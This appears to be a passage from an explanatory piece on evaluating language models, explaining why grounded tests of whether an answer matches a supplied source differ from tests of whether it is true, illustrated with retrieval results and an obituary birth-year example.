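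An answer can match the supplied text and still be false, because the text itself may be false. If a search returned one of the fabricated papers on Zenodo, an answer naming Elena Vasquez as the paper's author could pass every check in this section.

Grounded tests also don't measure what a model knows. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro have almost the same grounding score, but Gemini 3 Pro recalled more than twice as many facts in the closed-book test.

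A grounded system needs a document to answer from, so if no available text records a person's birthday, it can only abstain. Even when the evidence exists, someone or something has to find it, and a test that supplies the right document doesn't measure that step. Pavlíček and colleagues first gave their system small collections chosen to contain the evidence, then had it search about 20 million Wikipedia passages or large archives of web pages. Its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

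One might object that a grounded test can reward false answers. Take a man born in 1911 whose obituary wrongly gives the year as 1912, and a model that has to say when he was born according to the obituary:

| Answer | Does the obituary support it? | Is it his true birth year? |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 | Yes | No |
| 1911 | No | Yes |
| 1905 | No | No |

Suppose an obituary says a person was born in 1912, when the correct year is 1911. A test of whether the obituary supports the model's answer gives full marks for 1912 and none for 1911. Checking whether the answer is true requires a separate test against an independent source, such as a birth certificate. A single score for both would hide what needs fixing. If the model answers 1905, the model is at fault, but if it answers 1912, the obituary needs correcting.
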